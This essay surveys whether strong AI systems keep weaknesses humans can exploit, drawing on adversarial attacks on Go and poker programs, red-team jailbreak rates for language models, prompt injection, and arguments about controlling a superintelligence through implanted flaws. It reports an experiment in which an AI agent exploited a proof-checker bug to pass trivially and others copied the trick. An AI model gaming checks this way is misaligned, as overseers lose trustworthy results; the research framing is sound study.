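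But *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) points out that the leverage belongs to the few people who control a chokepoint, such as the chips or the data centres, and they may not use it on everyone else's behalf. In the paper's model, leverage is enough only while the AI's dependence on people and the cost of a conflict to the AI together exceed the share that people need. As the dependence shrinks, the AI also has less to gain from trading with them. Similarly, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) predicts that unions will lose leverage once employers can use AI instead of workers.

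### Five conditions

People can make use of a weakness, of whatever kind, only if it meets five conditions:

1. It is systematic, so that someone can tell when it will appear.
2. A party weaker than the system can find it.
3. That party can trigger it.
4. It lasts after its discovery.
5. It affects something that matters.

A weakness can be systematic in this sense even if the errors are random. Suppose an AI tosses a coin to price a $10 item at $9 or $11. Customers who buy at either price pay $10 on average and gain nothing. Customers who know what the item is worth can buy only at $9 and gain a dollar each time. They can't predict the next price, but they see it before deciding whether to buy. The invented bank account is different because the thief learns the number too late to open the account.

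Finding a weakness usually takes many attempts. Someone with unrestricted access to a chatbot can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work, but someone negotiating a single contract with an AI may get only one try. A failed trick could also make the system or its owners more cautious. Davis and colleagues doubt that a player whose strategy stays private needs to worry much about opponents learning to exploit it fully.

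A well-known weakness may still be hard to trigger. Everyone knows that data centres need electricity, but few people can cut the power to one. A system that lacks a skill can often choose work that doesn't require it. *On Jaggedness* predicts that AI will prompt people to build new sequences of tasks in which it is likely to succeed at every step, and a system that kept to such a sequence would never need help. Errors are often hard to find but easy to trigger, because the attacker may only have to send the right message.

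Whether a weakness lasts depends partly on who else learns about it. According to the 2016 work on Bayesian exploitation, an opponent may improve or adapt, leaving the attacker prepared for a strategy the opponent no longer uses. An AI company can repair a flaw for all its users at once, so a trick may stop working for everyone after its first public use. Dependence on a particular chip factory is likely to last longer, since building another takes years.

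*On Jaggedness* distinguishes work in which one success is enough from work in which one failure can be catastrophic. An AI that searches for mathematical proofs can fail nine times in ten and still be useful if its attempts are easy to check, so an opponent who made it fail slightly more often would gain almost nothing. An AI that guards a bank has to stop every attack, so one reliable trick could be enough to rob it. When the AI is the attacker, it has the advantage, because it needs only one plan that works and can choose one that doesn't use its weakest abilities.

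A defender can stop a weakness from being exploited without fixing it, by removing any one of the conditions that exploitation requires. A bank could keep a gullible AI but limit how many messages each customer can send it, which would make the flaw harder to find. It could also have a person approve every large payment, which would limit how much money the flaw could lose.

### Making up for a weakness

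Many systems get around a weakness by using another ability or outside help. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for when a strength compensates for a profound weakness. For example, models without long-term memory often rely on a large context window, which lets them take in a lot of text at once. A programmer can put a whole codebase into the window instead of expecting the model to remember it. Models that recall facts unreliably can look them up with a search tool.

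Hendrycks and colleagues think these workarounds can create a brittle illusion of general ability. That is a good reason not to give a model full marks for memory just because it has a large context window. But whether humans could exploit the gap depends on whether the workaround holds up against someone trying to break it. A chess player gains nothing from an opponent's poor eyesight while the opponent is wearing glasses, but might gain a lot if the glasses fell off.

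A system with no long-term memory can't learn from being cheated, so a trick that works today should work again tomorrow, and every other weakness it has lasts longer as a result. Good notes can make up for the missing memory. If the system records that a customer lied about a refund and reads the note when the customer returns, the same lie won't work again.

However, the system can write down only what it notices. If a customer makes twenty small claims, each of them plausible, the system may never write a note that reveals the pattern. Notes also leave things out, which may be why GPT-6 Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it had only its own notes. Worse, anyone who can edit the notes can falsify the system's record of what happened.

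Keeping everything in the context window avoids having to choose what to write down, but Hendrycks and colleagues say that very long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload a model's attention and don't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. An opponent could exploit this by dragging out a negotiation or burying the one important fact in paperwork. A model that uses search tools to look facts up depends on the pages it finds, and an opponent may be able to write some of those pages. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that searching a database doesn't replace a memory of the system's own private dealings.

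An AI that can't handle physical objects may still be able to hire people who can. *On Jaggedness* describes a hypothetical AI that gives a task to a human exactly when the human would do it better. That AI could make up for having no hands by paying a wage and perhaps waiting longer. People could exploit the inability only if they knew what the work was for and refused it together. If one person in ten would accept a job and the AI asks thirty people, the chance that at least one says yes is about 96%.

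Refusing to do a job for the AI is more likely to work if the job needs rare skills or a large workforce, as running a chip factory does, or if a government can block the payments. In those cases, the AI can hire people to do what it can't, but it then depends on them. Hiring still helps the AI if it can choose from many workers, but a single specialist who knows that nobody else can do the job is in a strong bargaining position.

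A workaround is especially likely to fail when the system has to notice that it needs help. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model could turn down a request it isn't good at and recommend a better-suited model. This should work when the deficit is obvious, such as when the model is given a document in a language it can't read. It is less likely to work for a system that misreads people. The system may have access to a specialist model that is excellent at spotting liars, but it has no reason to consult that model if a good liar has already convinced it.

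The system could consult the specialist about everyone it deals with, and act only when both models rate the person as trustworthy. Suppose each model misses one lie in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one lie in a hundred. If they learned from similar data, they may miss many of the same lies, which would make the second check much less useful. Even one in a hundred may be too many if a liar can keep trying, because someone who finds a lie that works can reuse it.

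## What superhuman game programs show about hidden weaknesses

In well-documented cases, people have used the same trick to repeatedly beat Go programs far stronger than they are. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

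KataGo, released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then looks ahead before choosing a move. How well it plays depends largely on how much it looks ahead, which is measured in "visits". Wang and colleagues estimate that without looking ahead, KataGo is about as good as a weak professional, and that with more than 128 visits it is better than any human. At 512 visits, they put its rating at about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human player. Under the usual rating formula, a player with that lead should win about 98% of games.

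### How to train a program to beat one opponent

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. Its network was much smaller than KataGo's and started with random weights. It played about a million games against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it wouldn't learn to imitate KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but had no access to its weights. They started the adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo and gave it a harder opponent each time it won often enough.

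The adversary first found a crude trick that exploits the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It got KataGo to pass while behind under the computer scoring rules, then passed too and won. Finding this trick took only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. After its last move, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, when it was about to lose by 86.

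Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of the next test. But the rule also stopped KataGo from passing in standoffs where whoever moves first loses stones, and where passing is the right move. Another adversary learned to create these standoffs.

The main result came from training an adversary against the repaired program. It found a much deeper flaw, which also worked on KataGo without the new rule:

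| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last row covers only 50 games, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Still, KataGo lost most of its games at ten million visits, where it searched about 2,400 times more than at 4,096 visits. A single move at that setting takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer.

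*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) later lowered the estimate of this adversary's training compute from 14% of KataGo's to 10%, because its estimate of KataGo's training compute was higher. An earlier version of the adversary, with about half as much training, won 94% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo with the passing rule.

### A ring of stones

The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it doesn't detect the danger. Its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and it often doesn't predict a loss until one move before the adversary captures the whole ring.

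An amateur would capture the stones in the middle. This would leave the adversary with little, because it tends to give up almost everything else on the board when its trap fails. Its training rewarded it only for beating KataGo. The adversary therefore loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals.

The ring also fools other programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. People did much better than the adversary because they could adapt the method to each opponent. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo run by somebody else. Pelrine also won after giving KataGo nine free stones at the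 start, an advantage that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used rings to beat several more top programs.

As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this flaw before, although professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo for years. Players far weaker than KataGo then exploited it, but they needed a machine to find it.

### Repairs that stopped only the last attack

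The ring weakness looks easy to fix, since a person can explain the defence to a beginner in a sentence and the program already plays far better than any human. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

KataGo's developer had introduced the first defence in December 2022, by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions with a ring. The original adversary soon won hardly any games. Adversaries with further training then won with variations of the ring, and one exploited a different mistake, in which KataGo gave away two stones when the rule against repeating a position would stop it from recapturing. The developer added these attacks to the practice positions in February 2024. By May, the win rate of the newest ring attack had dropped from 65% to 3%, and that of the two-stone trick from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained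 another adversary, which used a bigger ring to win 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

For the second defence, the researchers trained an adversary and a defender in turn for nine rounds, so that the defender would face many attacks before real opponents used them. The final defender beat every adversary it had trained against, but not the next one.

The third defence was a new kind of network. KataGo's network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, and its developer suspected that it had learned a local test of whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top professionals but was still vulnerable to the ring attack.

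| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
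| Nine rounds of training | Ring, independent adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure looks odd because the transformer had little training and because the attacker's total includes all the compute used for the original adversary. Adapting that adversary to the transformer took about 70% as much compute as training the transformer.

The defences helped somewhat. The independent adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Some of the newer attacks were harder for a person to copy. Pelrine could make the two-stone trick work only when KataGo didn't search, and he needed more than 20 attempts to win with one of the ring attacks at 512 visits. But the bigger ring beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on the third try. In concurrent work that Tseng and colleagues cite, a network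 combining the two designs resisted the ring better than a conventional one of similar size, though not completely.

Repairing a known flaw also took much less computation than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, the defender's training took 282 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor) and the adversary's took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The defender still lost because the adversary trained last. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully secure, and that the main obstacle is the computation needed to generate them.

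They also propose a standard that none of these programs meets. A system is "human-robust" if an all-knowing observer could never substantially improve its results by handing some of its decisions to a person of ordinary skill. This is close to what the previous section called efficiency relative to humans. KataGo fails this standard even when the substitute is an amateur, because an amateur would almost always capture the stones inside the ring.

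### Poker programs that would have done better to fold

Poker programs had a similar problem for a different reason. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards and can bet as much as they have. The game has more than 10^160 decision points, far too many to solve, so the best programs of the mid-2010s solved a simplified version that treated similar hands as identical and included only a few bet sizes.

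Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured how much an opponent could win from such programs. They used a method called local best response, which starts by treating every hand the program could hold as equally likely. Each time the program acts, the method looks up how often the program would do that with each hand and updates the probabilities. It then picks its own move by looking one bet ahead, on the assumption that nobody will bet again afterwards. If the pot is *P*, staying in costs *c*, the program folds with probability *f*, and the method would win with probability *w* if the program stayed in, then raising by *a* is worth

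$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\left[\,w(P+a) - (1-w)(c+a)\,\right]$$

For example, suppose the pot holds 10 chips, staying in is free, and the method has a 40% chance of winning if nobody bets again. Checking is then worth 4 chips. If the program would fold to a bet of 10 chips 60% of the time, and the method would win 30% of the time when called, betting is worth 5.6 chips, so the method bluffs without any built-in concept of bluffing.

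The table gives each program's losses in big blinds per hand. A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand. A negative number means the program won.

| Program | Losses when the method could only call or fold | Greatest losses found |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1.05 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 0.72 | 4.79 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 0.52 | 4.02 |
| Act1 2016 | 0.41 | 3.30 |
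| Program with no simplification of the cards | −0.42 | 2.40 |

Against a well-prepared opponent, all five poker programs would have lost more than the 0.75 big blinds per hand that a player loses by folding every hand. Their tournament results did not reveal this weakness. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the main annual competition for poker programs in 2016, where the margin in each match between the top three was less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Slumbot also beat Act1, even though Act1 was less exploitable.

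Most of the weakness came from treating similar hands as identical. The last program in the table didn't do this, and it beat local best response when that method was limited to the bet sizes the program had trained on. The program lost heavily when the method could use other sizes. It still simplified betting, because handling every card exactly left room for only a few bet sizes.

In 2015, the poker program Cepheus became almost impossible to exploit when it essentially solved limit hold'em, a version of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 10^14 decision points. This took more than 900 years of processor time and 11 terabytes of storage. The same effect appears on small Go boards. The original ring attack never won on a board smaller than 12 by 12, and KataGo's developer regards 8 by 8 Go as tentatively solved. In both games, the weaknesses disappeared when a program came close to perfect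 play, which required a game small enough to work out almost completely.

The poker results are weaker evidence than the Go results about what people could exploit. Local best response has to know how the program would play each of up to 1,326 possible hands, while a person at the table sees only the bets, so Lisý and Bowling don't show that a human could have won. In 2018 Brown and Sandholm reported that their own no-limit program had beaten top professionals. Those professionals didn't find a flaw they could use in the time they had, though the result doesn't measure how exploitable the program was.

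### How much carries over to general AI

The Go results show that a system can play at a superhuman level on average and still have weaknesses that much weaker opponents can exploit. Tseng and colleagues argue that other kinds of AI will be harder to secure than Go programs, which are further above human level than most AI systems, face opponents who can only make legal moves, and don't have to sacrifice ordinary strength to become harder to trick. If defences fail for Go programs, they will probably fail for these other systems too.

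Repairs have failed to generalise in other fields too. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of neural networks, describes a long cycle in which each defence counters a specific attack and a different attack then defeats it. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same problem in a network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network reduced successful attacks on its main weak point by 96%, but a new attacker then found another.

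We don't know why the Go programs have this flaw, so it's unclear how far the result extends to other systems. The transformer experiment suggests that the network's design isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that trains only against itself may never see a ring built as a trap, but they can't rule out a more general problem with deep learning. If self-play is the cause, a system that learned from human writing might not have this weakness, though it could have others.

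KataGo also had three limitations that a general AI system might not share. The first is that its weights were fixed. Current language models' weights don't normally change between releases either, but the models can change their behaviour without retraining. A user can explain the ring to a language model in a sentence, and the model can apply the advice at once if it understands it. KataGo can't take advice, so its developer had to retrain it, and the original adversary's win rate took several hundred million training steps to collapse.

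KataGo's second handicap was that it couldn't detect that it kept losing in the same way. It starts each game with no record of the last one, so Pelrine could use the same idea 15 times in a row. A person would have become suspicious after two or three games. A general system with good long-term memory should too, though not every definition of AGI requires such memory. Even with a perfect memory, a system has to work out which of its moves was the mistake. KataGo's estimates of its winning chances would make the mistake seem later than it was, because they stay high until the ring is almost lost.

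KataGo's third handicap was that its attackers had unlimited attempts. A general system shares this handicap if outsiders can download it, as they can with an open-weight model. Keeping the model on a company's own servers gives only partial protection, because an attacker may be able to practise on a similar system. Players developed the ring attack on KataGo and then used it against FineArt, a program whose code isn't public.

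A general system could also decline to play or ask another program for a second opinion, but it would have no reason to do either if it rated its chances of winning as highly as KataGo did. A system with a good memory that could learn from advice would share only one of the three handicaps, attackers' unlimited attempts, and only where outsiders could practise on it or a similar system. The Go results are therefore better evidence about today's language models than about an AGI that learns from experience.

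### Whether stronger models are harder to fool

As Go programs got stronger, some weaknesses disappeared and others emerged. An early version of KataGo, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that made random moves. The strongest version did far better against that opponent. But the adversary that beat the strongest version did badly against one of the earliest, and the transformer program's weakness to rings grew as the program improved. Perhaps a program has to learn a rule for judging large groups before anyone can exploit the cases where the rule fails.

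Recent tests of language models don't show steady progress either. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measured how often attackers could get three of Anthropic's models to produce harmful answers. Attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against its successor in the study, Fable 5, but 8.19% against Fable 5.1, a minor update. Part of the rise came from Fable 5.1 refusing less often. It answered 76.4% of a matched set of hostile requests, while Fable 5 answered 56.1%. A model that refuses more often looks more robust even if it is no better at recognising a trick. For one type of attack, though, the gap remained among the requests the models answered, so the update had made the model easier to fool in at least that respect.

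These figures compare three releases, and they show that a newer model can be less robust than the one it replaces. They can't isolate the effect of scale, because a company may change a model's size, training and safeguards all at once.

Training aimed directly at robustness has had clearer effects. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a language model against another model that was learning to attack it. Depending on the type of attack, attacks that adapted to their target succeeded 45% to 62% of the time before this training and 7% to 25% afterwards. This large improvement matters much less against an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, for example, reducing the chance of success from 6% to 3% only raises the average number of tries needed from about 17 to 33.

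## Whether a superintelligence would still have weaknesses humans could find

Many people expect that a superintelligence, unlike KataGo, would not keep falling for the same trick, because it would understand the trick at least as well as its opponents. Arbital, an online reference work whose AI pages are mostly by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, bases a definition and an argument on this expectation.

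### If people can see the mistake, so can the system

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to a person if it never makes a real error that the person could systematically predict. The person can't tell which way the agent's estimates will be wrong, and can't think of a plan that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it chose. An agent might be efficient only in chess, or only relative to beginners. An agent that was efficient in every domain, relative to all of humanity, would almost surely be a superintelligence.

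An efficient agent can still be wrong. For example, a superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but if people could work out that its estimate would be 10% too high, it could follow the same reasoning and lower the estimate. Arbital compares this with the share prices of large companies, which often turn out to have been wrong, although hardly anyone can predict which will rise or fall by 10% in the next month.

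Written out in full, the argument that a superintelligence would be efficient needs four premises:

1. The system can represent every hypothesis and every plan that people can.
2. It has the information that people have.
3. It searches well enough to find the mistakes that people find.
4. It corrects the mistakes it finds.

If all four hold, the system has already corrected any mistake that people could predict. A comment under Arbital's page gives a shorter proof. A superintelligence is better than people at predicting its own errors, so it would predict any bias that people could, and an AI that knew about a bias would remove it.

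An efficient system could still lose. A superintelligence that started a chess game without its queen might lose to a grandmaster even if no human could improve on any of its moves. Similarly, people who controlled an efficient system's electricity could have power over it.

No agent today is efficient relative to all people, except in very narrow domains such as noughts and crosses. A chess program is efficient relative to an ordinary player, who will never recognise a mistake in its play. Arbital leaves open whether a grandmaster with hours to think could find a better move. Companies are much further from efficiency. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive, because investors had known for years that keeping him was a mistake but had no way to profit by correcting it.

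### Better on average or better every time

The Go program KataGo was better than any human player and still lost most of its games to opponents who targeted its weakness. Whether a superintelligence could have such a flaw depends on what counts as a single problem. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes a superintelligence as better than any human at every cognitive problem, and concludes that it would be efficient in every domain. This conclusion follows from the definition if each Go position is a separate problem, because the system would never miss a move that a person would find. It doesn't follow if Go as a whole is one problem, since the best player in the world can still misjudge particular positions.

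The shorter proof has the same problem. A system could be generally better than people at predicting its own errors and still overlook one that people notice. And if a superintelligence only has to surpass people at "virtually all" tasks, predicting its own errors might be one of the exceptions.

Even the theory of ideal agents relies on averages. Genewein and colleagues take inspiration from the Legg-Hutter score, which measures an agent's intelligence by its performance in every environment that a computer could simulate. For an agent *π*, the score is

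$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here *V* is the reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run exactly, gets the highest possible score. No agent does better on average, but Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment.

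Under the formula, a trap may also have very little effect on the score. If the shortest description of a trap takes 50 bits, failing completely in it lowers an agent's score by at most 2⁻⁵⁰, which is less than a quadrillionth. A real flaw would probably show up in many related environments and lower the score by more than that, but an agent could have one and still score extremely well.

Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, under which a system is a superintelligence if it does virtually as well alone as with help from a large group of people. This comes closer to efficiency, because people could hardly ever improve such a system's decisions. But the comparison still uses an overall score, so a system could meet this definition despite having a rare weakness that people would have caught.

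### The Achilles Heel hypothesis

The argument from efficiency assumes that a system corrects the mistakes it finds. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, questions this. His Achilles Heel hypothesis is that a highly capable agent, possibly even a superintelligence, can have a lasting flaw in how it makes decisions, which leads it to choose obviously badly when an opponent sets up the right situation. An Achilles Heel has four properties:

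- **Implantability:** design or training can introduce it.
- **Stability:** it stays in the system over time.
- **Impairment:** it causes failures in niche situations.
- **Subtlety:** it does little or no harm in typical situations.

A subtle flaw could go unnoticed because developers look for failures in the situations they expect, and customers don't complain about flaws they never encounter.

Casper takes his examples from puzzles about decision theories, which are rules for making choices. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses whatever it expects to cause the best outcome. This usually works well, but it fails in a game that Casper credits to Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. Before the agent chooses between two boxes, a predictor who has its source code works out which one it will choose. The predictor puts −$1 in that box, so that choosing it costs a dollar, and $3 in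 the other.

The agent reasons that its choice can't change what is already in the boxes. If it thinks there is a probability *p* that the predictor expected it to take box A, then on average it expects to receive

$$E(A) = -p + 3(1-p) = 3-4p \qquad E(B) = 3p-(1-p) = 4p-1$$

| Probability that the predictor expected A | Expected gain from A | Expected gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.60 | −$0.60 |
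| 50% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 90% | −$0.60 | $2.60 |

Whatever the agent believes, at least one box seems to be worth $1 or more, so it plays. A perfect predictor has put the −$1 in whichever box the agent takes, so it loses $1 each round. Over 100 rounds, an agent that thought each box equally likely to hold the −$1 would expect to win $100 but would lose $100.

Past losses don't help the agent much, because they show that the predictor is good but not which box has the $3 this time. If the agent notices that it is about to take A, it can infer that A probably has the −$1, which makes B look better, but the predictor foresaw that change of mind too.

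The trick works only against a predictable agent. If the predictor is right with probability *q*, the agent's average gain is 3 − 4*q* dollars, so it loses money only if the predictor is right more than 75% of the time. An agent that chose by an unpredictable coin toss would make a dollar per round on average. People couldn't predict a superintelligence's choices that well just by thinking about them, but a company might do it by running an exact copy of the system on the same inputs.

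Another of Casper's examples does not involve a predictor. An agent has to choose between two envelopes. Each holds at least $8, and one holds twice as much as the other. The agent picks one, containing *X* dollars, and can pay $1 to swap. If it refuses to assume anything about which amounts are likely, it may reason that the other envelope is equally likely to hold 2*X* or *X*/2, an average of 1.25*X*. Since *X* is at least 8, swapping seems to gain at least $2 on average, so it pays. By the same reasoning, it would then pay to swap back.

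Anyone with two envelopes could try this, but the agent could easily see through it. Casper grants that the agent could notice the envelopes are symmetrical and that it has no reason to swap. It's hard to imagine a superintelligence paying to swap a third time. The game with the boxes is harder to escape, since each choice follows correctly from the agent's rule, but it requires a very good predictor.

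### Whether such a flaw would last

A capable agent might notice that it kept losing and change how it makes decisions. Casper largely accepts this, and thinks a system could fix some Achilles Heels by learning about them, perhaps from papers like his. He observes that in a closely related puzzle, an agent using causal decision theory would choose in advance to rewrite its own code, because the predictor would then read the new code and predict differently. But if the agent still has its old code when it faces the puzzle, and the prediction has already been made, it still chooses badly.

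The agent could also build a successor without the flaw. Casper argues that an agent with any minimally useful decision theory can recognise the theory's mistakes when it uses the theory to choose which decision theory to follow. And if an unusual training procedure caused the flaw, the system may not use that procedure on its successor. He concludes that most Achilles Heels are not stable by default once a system creates successors or assistants.

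This is a big concession, because a system that repeatedly improves itself keeps building successors. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, which claims only that a superintelligence can have a stable flaw. Casper says the hypothesis would be false if people could rarely or never build such a system. The hypothesis doesn't imply that the first superintelligence will have a stable flaw.

Ordinary training might still introduce a flaw like this by accident. According to Casper, an agent tends towards causal decision theory if it learns from what would have happened under other choices as well as from what did happen. The agent might also fail to repair the flaw completely. It would reason that rewriting its code can affect only later predictions, so it might see no reason to protect itself against a predictor who had copied the code before the rewrite.

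People might even introduce a weakness deliberately. Casper discusses making a system indifferent to being switched off, and persuading it that it lives in a simulation whose creators would shut it down for misbehaving. He says the problem of successors doesn't necessarily apply to these two weaknesses. But the belief in a simulation might still fade as years passed and no creators intervened.

A stable flaw might still be of little use to people. Casper points out that controlling a system through bad bets works only if it follows the rules, and a powerful enough system could simply take the money. The system also accepts a bad bet because it expects a reward, so people could get the same behaviour by offering a real one.

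### What each route to superintelligence would carry over

The weaknesses of a real superintelligence would depend on how it was built. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could all happen at once: scaling up current methods, finding new ones, combining many AGIs into a collective, and having AI improve AI.

Scaling would probably preserve weaknesses that come from how models learn. Genewein and colleagues suggest that models state falsehoods partly because their training text isn't labelled with how uncertain each statement is. A larger model trained on the same kind of text would have the same problem. They also describe "self-delusions", which can occur when a model learns to act from records of other people's actions, because the records don't show everything that caused those actions. Scaling should more easily fix weaknesses that come from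 a lack of memory or computing power.

But a weakness can shrink even when its cause remains. These problems have all become somewhat less severe in newer models, as developers added other kinds of training and software. Genewein and colleagues don't know whether this will continue. A model trained on human writing may also inherit some human blind spots, which would be hard to exploit because the people looking for them would share them.

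**A new method** could remove a weakness that all current models have, and would make much of what people know about attacking current models obsolete. It could also introduce weaknesses that nobody has looked for. For example, Genewein and colleagues expect an AGI-level system to keep learning after its release, and its opponents could then try to teach it falsehoods, perhaps over many harmless-looking conversations. Old flaws can also survive a new design, as they did in the Go program with a different kind of network.

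A collective could be superintelligent even if each of its members was only about as capable as a person. Genewein and colleagues think that millions of fast AGIs working together might qualify. The members would still have an AGI's weaknesses. The collective might design better medicines than any research institute while the member that answers its email was still as gullible as a lone AGI. What someone could gain by lying to that member would depend on what it could do without asking the others.

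If the members are copies of one model, they may also share its flaws. If eleven systems vote and each is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong about 1.2% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. An opponent who asked a question that one copy gets wrong would then fool all eleven. Anyone who could practise on one copy would learn how to attack the rest.

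Copies don't always behave identically, however, because they may have different instructions and experiences. A copy that makes a mistake while writing a program might notice the same mistake while reviewing another copy's program. The group could then correct the program, and perhaps also train every copy not to repeat the mistake. If it corrected only the program, outsiders who saw only correct results would have no way to find the underlying flaw, but someone who reached a copy whose work nobody checked could still encounter it.

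Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it rewrite a hard problem as a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, but several agents objected, tried to alert the conference organisers and finally staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think the objectors could have stopped the cheating if they had been able to punish the cheaters or call in the experimenters. A collective therefore needs members who can both notice a problem and act on it.

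The members of a collective of different specialists would be less likely to share a flaw. But an opponent would have more kinds of members to study, and some fields might have only one specialist, whose work no other member could check.

**AI that improves AI** could remove weaknesses faster than people can find them, but only those its tests reveal. Genewein and colleagues note that each generation can learn from data the previous one produced, including proofs, software and reasoning. If the older system has a subtle misconception, the data may contain it, and a newer system trained on that data may still score well on tests the older one wrote. People outside the process might notice the misconception because they had learned from other sources, but they would need some reason to look for it, and a system that was still improving could discover it first.

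### Why a good predictor can be misled

Language models' vulnerability to prompt injection might survive all four routes. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Genewein and colleagues suggest that this vulnerability may be unavoidable in optimal predictors that learned from data whose patterns change.

The idea comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to predict sequences of zeros and ones. Each sequence was like a series of tosses of a biased coin, except that the coin was sometimes replaced by one with a different bias. The networks were not given the times of these changes, so to predict well they had to infer from the recent symbols whether the coin had changed. The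 best networks predicted almost as well as the optimal algorithms for this problem.

A predictor that adapts quickly is also easy to mislead. One of the algorithms in the study estimates the chance of a one as (*c* + ½)/(*n* + 1), where *c* is the number of ones among the last *n* symbols from the same coin. Suppose 100 zeros are followed by five ones. If the coin never changed, the formula gives a 5% chance that the next symbol will be a one. If it changed after the zeros, only the five ones count and the chance is 92%. The five ones are nearly 100 million times more likely if the coin changed, so even a predictor that had assigned a very low probability to a change at that point should now assign it a probability near 100%.

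An attacker who inserted those five ones could therefore control the next prediction. A predictor that ignored them would be harder to fool, but it would respond more slowly when the coin really changed. Similarly, a language model has to recognise when a document changes topic or a user gives it a new task. Genewein and colleagues think the mechanism that lets it do this plausibly also makes it vulnerable to prompt injection.

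The experiments used only sequences of zeros and ones and didn't test this idea on language models. But the networks that had come closest to the optimal algorithm in training seemed to be the least robust when tested on sequences in which the changes followed a different pattern.

A system that only makes predictions may have no way to avoid being misled, but an agent can check before acting. Suppose a company's AI receives messages saying that a supplier has a new bank account, and 99% of them are genuine. If a forged message looks exactly like a genuine one, the AI can't tell them apart by reading them, however intelligent it is. If it believes every message, it will be right 99% of the time, but every such forger will succeed. If the next payment is $50,000, believing the message loses $500 on average, so it's worth spending $5 to phone the supplier on the old number. The forger then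 succeeds only if the AI can't check or if the forger can also answer that phone.

### Limits that no intelligence removes

Some limits apply to any system, however intelligent. Genewein and colleagues list several, including the speed of light, the energy computers need, the time physical experiments take and the impossibility of measuring everything exactly. Some problems require more computation than any computer could do, and there are some questions in logic that no procedure can settle.

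Most of these limits give people no advantage, because people have them too. Neither a superintelligence nor a grandmaster can play provably perfect chess, because that would require searching far too many positions. Approximate solutions are also often good enough. Chess programs beat every human without coming close to an exhaustive search, and Genewein and colleagues expect that a superintelligence could often do well on problems it can't solve exactly.

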